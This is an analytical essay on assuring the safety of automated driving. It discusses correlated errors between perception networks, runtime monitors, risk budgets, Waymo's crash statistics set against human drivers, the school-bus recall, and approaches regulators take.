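Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired image classifiers. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. On small colour photographs, training on different images lowered it from 0.74 to about 0.65. Using different network designs made almost no difference, so a developer who buys two detectors trained on the same public dataset may get little redundancy. When both networks were very confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly. Wrong labels may explain part of this, because two networks that both classify an image correctly are both counted as wrong if its label is wrong.

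The team then gave five networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to stand in for different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five networks still failed together on 3% of the digits, whereas independent networks with the same accuracy would have done so on about 0.1%. Training networks to make different errors reduced the correlation further but also made the individual networks less accurate. In one test with letters, pushing the correlation below 0.3 lowered average accuracy from 91% to 72%. These are toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar. Those sensors differ physically, so their errors may well be less correlated, but how much less would have to be measured on the road.

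BMW relies on this physical difference. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind the company's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their examples, which uses simplified numbers, a vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small number of misses, the team estimates miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by 99%.

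Werling and colleagues justify the independence assumption by the different types of sensor and limit it to a "first analysis". Their framework analyses dependent performance in a separate step. That step matters because if every pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.25, the probability of failure would be between 0.07% and 0.14%, at least 60 times the estimate.

Showing that the correlation between two channels' errors is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose the pair has to meet the limit of 1 in 5,000. If their errors are independent, each channel may miss 1.4% of encounters, and showing this takes only about 260 encounters without a miss. But the correlation also has to be below roughly 0.014. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that takes about 13,500 encounters even if the true correlation is zero, nearly as many as the 15,000 needed for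 a direct test. Developers can avoid this testing only by supporting independence with other evidence, such as the physics of the sensors.

Sensors that rely on different physics can still fail from a shared cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. The assumption can fail when software delays or freezes the sensor data before the vehicle combines them. Calibration faults are also hard to notice, because each sensor appears healthy while reporting objects in the wrong place. If a camera points half a degree to one side, a child 50 metres away appears 44 cm from the true position, which is almost the child's whole width. Anything the developers overlooked can also affect every channel. If no dataset contains a child in a reflective raincoat,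 every network trained on those datasets may fail on one.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor estimates whether the detector's output can be trusted. Some monitors compare the input with the training data, as SMIRK's safety cage does. Others check the output for plausibility or look for unusual activity inside the network. After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, ignore the detector or ask a driver to take over.

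Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor to predict when the detector YOLOv5 would miss an object. The monitor learned ten human-readable rules based on eight image properties, including weather, time of day, brightness and contrast. One rule marks detection as unreliable on city streets on clear nights if the image is very dark and low in contrast. The researchers compared this "fuzzy" monitor with four others on BDD100K, a large set of street images. They tested how well each monitor recognised images with any missed object, and then images with a hazardous miss, meaning a car overlooked in the area directly ahead.

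The table below gives rates calculated from their results. A monitor that raises alarms at random should catch a share of misses about equal to the share of images it flags, so a useful monitor has to catch a clearly larger share.

| Monitor | Any miss: images with an alarm | Any miss: caught | Hazardous miss: images with an alarm | Hazardous miss: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44% | 51% | 43% | 40% |
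| Naive Bayes | 39% | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 40% | 47% | 40% | 23% |
| Neural network | 8% | 7% | 77% | 85% |
| Fuzzy rules | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

None of the monitors does clearly better. The neural network caught 85% of the hazardous misses, but it raised an alarm on 77% of the images. There were only about a dozen hazardous misses, so it caught perhaps one more than random alarms of the same frequency would have. About half of the alarms for any miss were false, as were nearly all of the alarms for hazardous misses. Small differences in the table mean little, because even the random monitor is 7 points away from its expected result. The share of images with a miss should also be the same for all five monitors, but it varies from 40% to 47%.

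Salvi and colleagues' monitor had few false alarms, but it caught none of the detector's hazardous misses. They nevertheless conclude that it reduces hazards without making the detector much less available. They attribute the small gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, but the detector still missed an object in at least 40% of the remaining images.

The result is less surprising given what the monitors could observe. Weather and brightness describe the whole image, so a monitor based on them can recognise that a street is dark but not that the detector has missed a child on it. A monitor based on the network's confidence would miss errors made with high confidence, and some of the errors in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments were of this kind. Monitors are therefore best suited to hazards tied to a recognisable condition, such as fog or a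 dirty lens, and do not cover rare objects in ordinary scenes.

The amount of extra computation depends on the design. Salvi and colleagues give no running times, but applying ten rules to eight values should need very little computing power. SMIRK's safety cage, by contrast, is a second network that the vehicle must also run. Taylor and colleagues avoid a second network by calculating 68 values for each box from the detector's outputs. Enlarging boxes or applying a calibrated threshold takes even less computation, and Andéol and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible compared with running the detector.

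### Who checks the monitor

Many monitors are themselves machine-learned. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, for example, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train theirs on deliberately degraded data. One possible objection is that this merely moves the safety burden from one network to another. Salvi and colleagues object similarly to earlier learned monitors, arguing that developers who cannot explain the detector cannot explain the monitor either.

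The amount of testing required supports the objection. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the limit is 1 in 5,000. The monitor then has to catch 98% of the misses. To show this with 95% confidence, developers need about 150 misses, and the monitor must catch them all. Collecting that many takes about 15,000 encounters with pedestrians, as many as testing the limit directly. Developers can produce misses faster by degrading images artificially, but then they have to show that the monitor does as well on real ones.

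Moving a strict safety requirement from the network to a monitor helps if the monitor is simple enough to verify without statistics. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system for an attentive driver. The driver could not control a sudden, violent steering movement, so preventing it requires ASIL D. A limiter that caps the steering force can do this without a camera or a network, and engineers can verify it like conventional software. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain. If the developers accept one such error per 1,000 hours, about 3,000 hours of driving without an error are enough to demonstrate that rate.

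The limiter works because it doesn't need to know what is on the road. Failing to brake for a child has no equally simple remedy. A cap on braking force would reduce the danger of needless braking, but it would also lengthen the stopping distance when a child is actually there. According to Werling and colleagues, compensating elsewhere in the vehicle no longer works from level 3 up, because the driver is not available to correct the remaining errors. Every component that helps recognise a dangerous situation and react to it then has to meet strict requirements, including the perception network, whose requirements the other components were supposed to ease.

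## Judging safety for the whole vehicle instead of hazard by hazard

From automation level 3 up, the perception network itself has to meet the strict limits, but no part of the network handles only one hazard. An alternative is to accept a vehicle if the total harm it causes is low enough. A vehicle that detects children poorly at dusk could then pass because it drives slowly wherever children might be, which is a good way to be safe. But it could also pass because it avoids so many crashes between cars that the injured children hardly affect the total, which is much harder to defend.

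### A budget for each kind of harm

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose replacing the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with an overall limit on harm. They argue that nobody can show a list of driving situations to be complete, because the list is practically endless. They also object that the usual analysis treats exposure to these situations as a fact about the road, although an automated vehicle's own driving decisions determine much of it.

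Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². This is a hazard for a human driver who expects full braking. An automated vehicle that has detected the fault can slow down and keep a longer distance. If its developers have also programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

Speed changes the demands on perception in a similar way. Suppose a child steps out between parked cars, and the vehicle takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 metres from 30 km/h. The requirement to detect the child at 23 metres therefore depends on the vehicle's speed, and developers can relax it by making the vehicle drive more slowly on that street.

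The budget works as follows:

1. Choose classes of consequence, from frightened pedestrians and dented bodywork up to deaths, and set a maximum frequency $F_j$ for each class $j$.
2. Divide all conceivable incidents into types, usually by what the vehicle hits and how fast. Every incident has to belong to exactly one type, which makes the list complete by definition.
3. Estimate what share of each type ends in each class.
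4. Give each type a maximum frequency, so that the contributions $f_{j,k}$ of all $n$ types stay below the limit in every class:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_{j,k} < F_j \quad \text{for every class } j$$

Each type then becomes a safety goal, for example that collisions with pedestrians at less than 10 km/h must occur less often than a stated frequency. The following budget is hypothetical and covers 100 million hours of driving. Only the split of slow collisions into 70% light injuries and 30% more serious ones comes from Warg and colleagues, who made it up as an illustration.

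| Incident type | Incidents allowed | Light injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 200 | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h | 40 | 12 | 22 | 6 |
| Collides with another vehicle | 150 | 120 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 390 | 272 | 109 | 9 |
| Limit | – | 500 | 100 | 10 |

This budget fails because it allows 109 serious injuries. The developers could cut the slow collisions with pedestrians from 200 to 165, which would bring serious injuries down to 98.5. They could instead cut the faster ones from 40 to 23, which would reduce serious injuries by about as much and also prevent two or three deaths.

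One advantage of a budget for the whole vehicle is that failure frequencies can be added up, unlike integrity levels. Under ISO 26262, a goal rated ASIL A can depend on thousands of software elements rated ASIL A and keep its rating however many there are. But if 1,000 elements each fail dangerously once in a million hours, the vehicle may fail once in 1,000 hours, and a budget makes that visible. The same budget also covers three causes of failure that the ISO standards treat separately: broken hardware, software mistakes, and misses by a network that works as designed.

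A budget would also give car makers a permitted failure rate to start from, which the engineers in the interviews lacked. But someone still has to turn "at most 40 faster collisions with pedestrians" into a limit on missed pedestrians. Warg and colleagues leave this step to the vehicle's design, where they concede much of the complexity remains. By the zero-failure rule, showing through test driving that a vehicle causes at most 10 deaths in 100 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 450 million miles at an average of 15 mph.

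The inequality would also hold if all six pedestrians killed in the table were children. Warg and colleagues wrote that such a budget would hardly be acceptable, even if the total were low compared with human driving. A separate incident type for collisions with children could fix this, but they advise against dividing incidents more finely than the perception requirements can match. Developers would therefore have to state and test how well the vehicle perceives children, which puts a hazard-specific requirement back into the budget.

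### Comparison with human drivers

Warg and colleagues do not specify how high the limits should be. They could be based on human crash rates. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published detailed comparisons of its taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers. It takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the areas where it operates, gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and calculates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance.

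The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's vehicles had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

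Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. The last column gives 95% ranges calculated from the counts. These ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rate as exact.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
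| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Across all crash types, Waymo's vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58, with an uncertainty range of roughly 85% to 99% for that reduction. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

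The size of the benefit depends on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Differences between cities call for more caution. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco's larger reduction, 90% compared with 71%, therefore comes entirely from the benchmark.

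Good independent evidence also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. This difference probably explains much of the weak result for rear-end crashes in Waymo's own table.

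The institute's study covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted 64 such crashes in driverless operation, so the reduction could range from about 59% to 75% by chance alone. According to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, possibly because of inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

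The headline in Streetsblog USA contains another objection, that average human driving is a low standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo had already written in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it wanted a benchmark closer to a normal, safe driver. But nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so there is no crash rate for such driving. Waymo does compare its vehicles with a model of an attentive driver in individual reconstructed situations.

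The figures also leave out freeways and combine all the software versions Waymo has used. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using a safety case that breaks down the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria. It doesn't offer these figures as proof that a new release is safe enough. So even the company with the strongest overall record says it analyses hazards separately.

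### The school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights while children get on or off. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator, vehicles with this software slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. They drove on because the software calculated that they might be in the bus's way. Waymo said that an older feature, which keeps vehicles from blocking buses, caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

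The first known case happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo vehicle drove around a bus in Atlanta and passed close to children who had just got off. Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles a week, and from that mileage NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before. The Austin school district had reported 19 violations by early December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the vehicle was still in the road.

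Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its vehicles now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the district counted five more incidents in November after Waymo had announced software updates. By late January 2026 the district's count was 23.

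Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another illegal pass in Austin on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

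Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depends on people who happen to see a violation. Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates that Waymo's vehicles did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at school buses. Waymo has claimed the opposite. Settling this requires knowing how many stopped buses the vehicles met, as well as how many they passed illegally.

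This hazard is common enough to test directly. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Showing that the vehicles illegally pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses would take about 30,000 stopped-bus encounters without a violation. If 3,000 of the weekly encounters involve a stopped bus, the test would take ten school weeks. The vehicles' own recordings could supply the count, provided that reviewers independent of the driving software decide which passes were illegal.

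Crash totals could not have revealed the problem, because none of the reported passes led to a collision. Even if one had injured a pedestrian, Waymo's count of injured pedestrians would have risen only from 7 to 8, and its reduction in pedestrian injuries would have fallen only from about 93% to 91%.

### What the recalls say about perception

The recall report describes a wrong decision by vehicles that had recognised the buses well enough to slow down or stop for them. A perception network could therefore have met a strict limit on missed school buses while the vehicle still drove past children. Waymo needed evidence about the vehicle's whole behaviour, showing that it stops and remains stopped until the bus has switched off its signals.

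*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case that occurred after the correction. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms.

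The question suggests that the software was unsure about the signals, which would be a weakness of perception or interpretation, but a human made the final error. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA is still investigating what caused the other incidents that occurred after the correction, so nobody can say how many of those incidents began with the network failing to recognise something.

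Other recalls show a similar mixture of perception and reaction problems. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was a problem of reaction. In June it recalled software that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Perception may have contributed in that case, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrong priorities between hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

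The collision most like the example of the child stepping off the kerb happened in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A girl ran into the road near her school from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo vehicle hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, Blad reports.

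If that account is right, the network worked as intended and better detection could not have prevented the collision, but a slightly lower speed might have. Over the same braking distance, a vehicle that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is examining how the vehicle was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including its speed. This case supports Warg and colleagues' point that driving style can matter more than the performance of a component.

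### Trading one hazard against the rest

The best argument for judging totals is that human drivers would have injured more people. By Waymo's figures, average drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, including 87 with pedestrians. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, where the human benchmark is 3.25. At those rates, if average drivers drove a million of those miles instead, there would be nearly three more injury crashes, whereas the illegal passes had injured nobody. The insurance institute's less favourable result for Austin makes this estimate uncertain, but that result covers an earlier period and a different kind of crash.

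A reader commenting on Koopman's article asks whether automated vehicles are worth accepting if they are less safe in a few rare situations but prevent many deaths overall. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that introducing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. A regulator who demanded proof for every hazard first would delay deployment, and people would be injured in crashes that the vehicles could have prevented.

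The reply is that a developer rarely has to choose between running the whole fleet and addressing one hazard. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the vehicles or used bus-tracking software to keep them away from stopped buses. Either measure would have kept most of the fleet's benefit in the meantime. With a limit on illegal passes, a developer can also detect the problem before anyone gets hurt. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, a developer tracking only injuries would see the first injury after 1,000 passes on average.

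Koopman also argues that a safety record from past miles is little evidence that new software is safe. The recall report supports this. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and a release the following month introduced behaviour that, according to Waymo, had not occurred in those miles. An overall record can justify confidence in how a company develops and checks its software, but it can't replace testing the latest changes.

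### When there is no list of objects

The perception requirements in the previous sections all depend on the network reporting objects. An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands and may never produce a list of objects. Without one, developers have no bounding boxes to enlarge and no pedestrian score whose threshold they could lower, and testers can't count how many children the model failed to detect.

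They can still count how often the vehicle fails to brake for one. The three factors in Salay and colleagues' formula then become two, because testers can't measure perception errors separately:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation})$$

Judging safety for the whole vehicle removes the need to translate a goal for the vehicle into a score for the network, which is where many of the interviewed engineers got stuck. The requirement can still be specific to a hazard, but it applies to the vehicle's behaviour.

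However, testing becomes more expensive because old recordings are less useful. Once an end-to-end model steers or brakes differently from the recorded vehicle, the recording no longer shows what the cameras would have captured, so testing the model requires closed-loop simulation or new driving. A failed test is also harder to diagnose. If the vehicle doesn't brake, the model may have failed to detect the child, or it may have detected the child and predicted that they would wait at the kerb.

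Developers can train an end-to-end model to report objects as well as plan a path, and many research models do both. A good score on reporting objects is weak evidence that the path is safe, because the model might report a child and still plan a path that does not account for the child. Object reporting can also improve while planning gets worse, or the reverse, and the two did move in opposite directions when Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive.

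Companies have responded by keeping some conventional structure. In December 2025, Waymo described a large model, trained end to end, that still produces explicit objects and road layouts, with a separate layer that checks the planned path. In January 2026, Nvidia said the driver assistance in Mercedes-Benz's new CLA uses an end-to-end model to drive and a conventional system running in parallel as a safeguard. Such a checker needs its own perception to detect, for example, a child in the planned path. The perception requirement then applies to the checker, and there is also the question of whether the two systems could fail together.

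Koopman would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules. For instance, a stop sign on the side of a bus means something different from one on a post and appears far less often in the training data. Koopman does not claim that this difficulty caused the incidents in Austin, and the recall report points instead to a conflict between a change in prediction and an older feature for giving way. Waymo's engineers could identify that conflict and correct it. With one network for everything, they might have found the illegal passes just as quickly but had a harder time explaining them.

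### What regulators ask for

Most rules combine tests for particular hazards with a requirement for overall safety. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the vehicle to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. This requirement concerns one hazard but applies to the vehicle as a whole, so the vehicle must meet it whether or not its software contains a list of objects. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, endorsed by a UN working party in January 2026, relies more on a safety case, an audit of the developer's safety management, and monitoring on the road.

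The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, comes closest to a risk budget. It gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, which equals the budget above of 10 deaths in 100 million hours. It also requires tests in specified traffic situations, so a low total risk is not enough for approval.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is more demanding than Waymo's benchmark of average drivers, but also harder to measure. China has so far controlled the risk partly through narrow permits. The first two level 3 models it approved, in December 2025, may drive themselves only on named roads, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing.

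In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve an automated driver before it goes on the road. It acts when a defect appears, examining one hazard at a time. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) concerned how Waymo's vehicles performed around stopped school buses and whether they could obey the laws that apply there. NHTSA continued that investigation despite the company's favourable crash totals.

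State regulators can also restrict where a vehicle drives. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026, after it began installing its fix for construction zones. In November, California barred its vehicles from freeways because several had entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall, this time for closed lanes. The ban removed one group of hazards from the operational design domain but let the taxis keep running on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

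Koopman would like federal standards to test such behaviour in advance at school buses, red lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. Koopman concedes that passing would not prove a vehicle safe. But the tests would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give regulators firmer grounds for a recall if a vehicle that had passed them later drove past a stopped bus.
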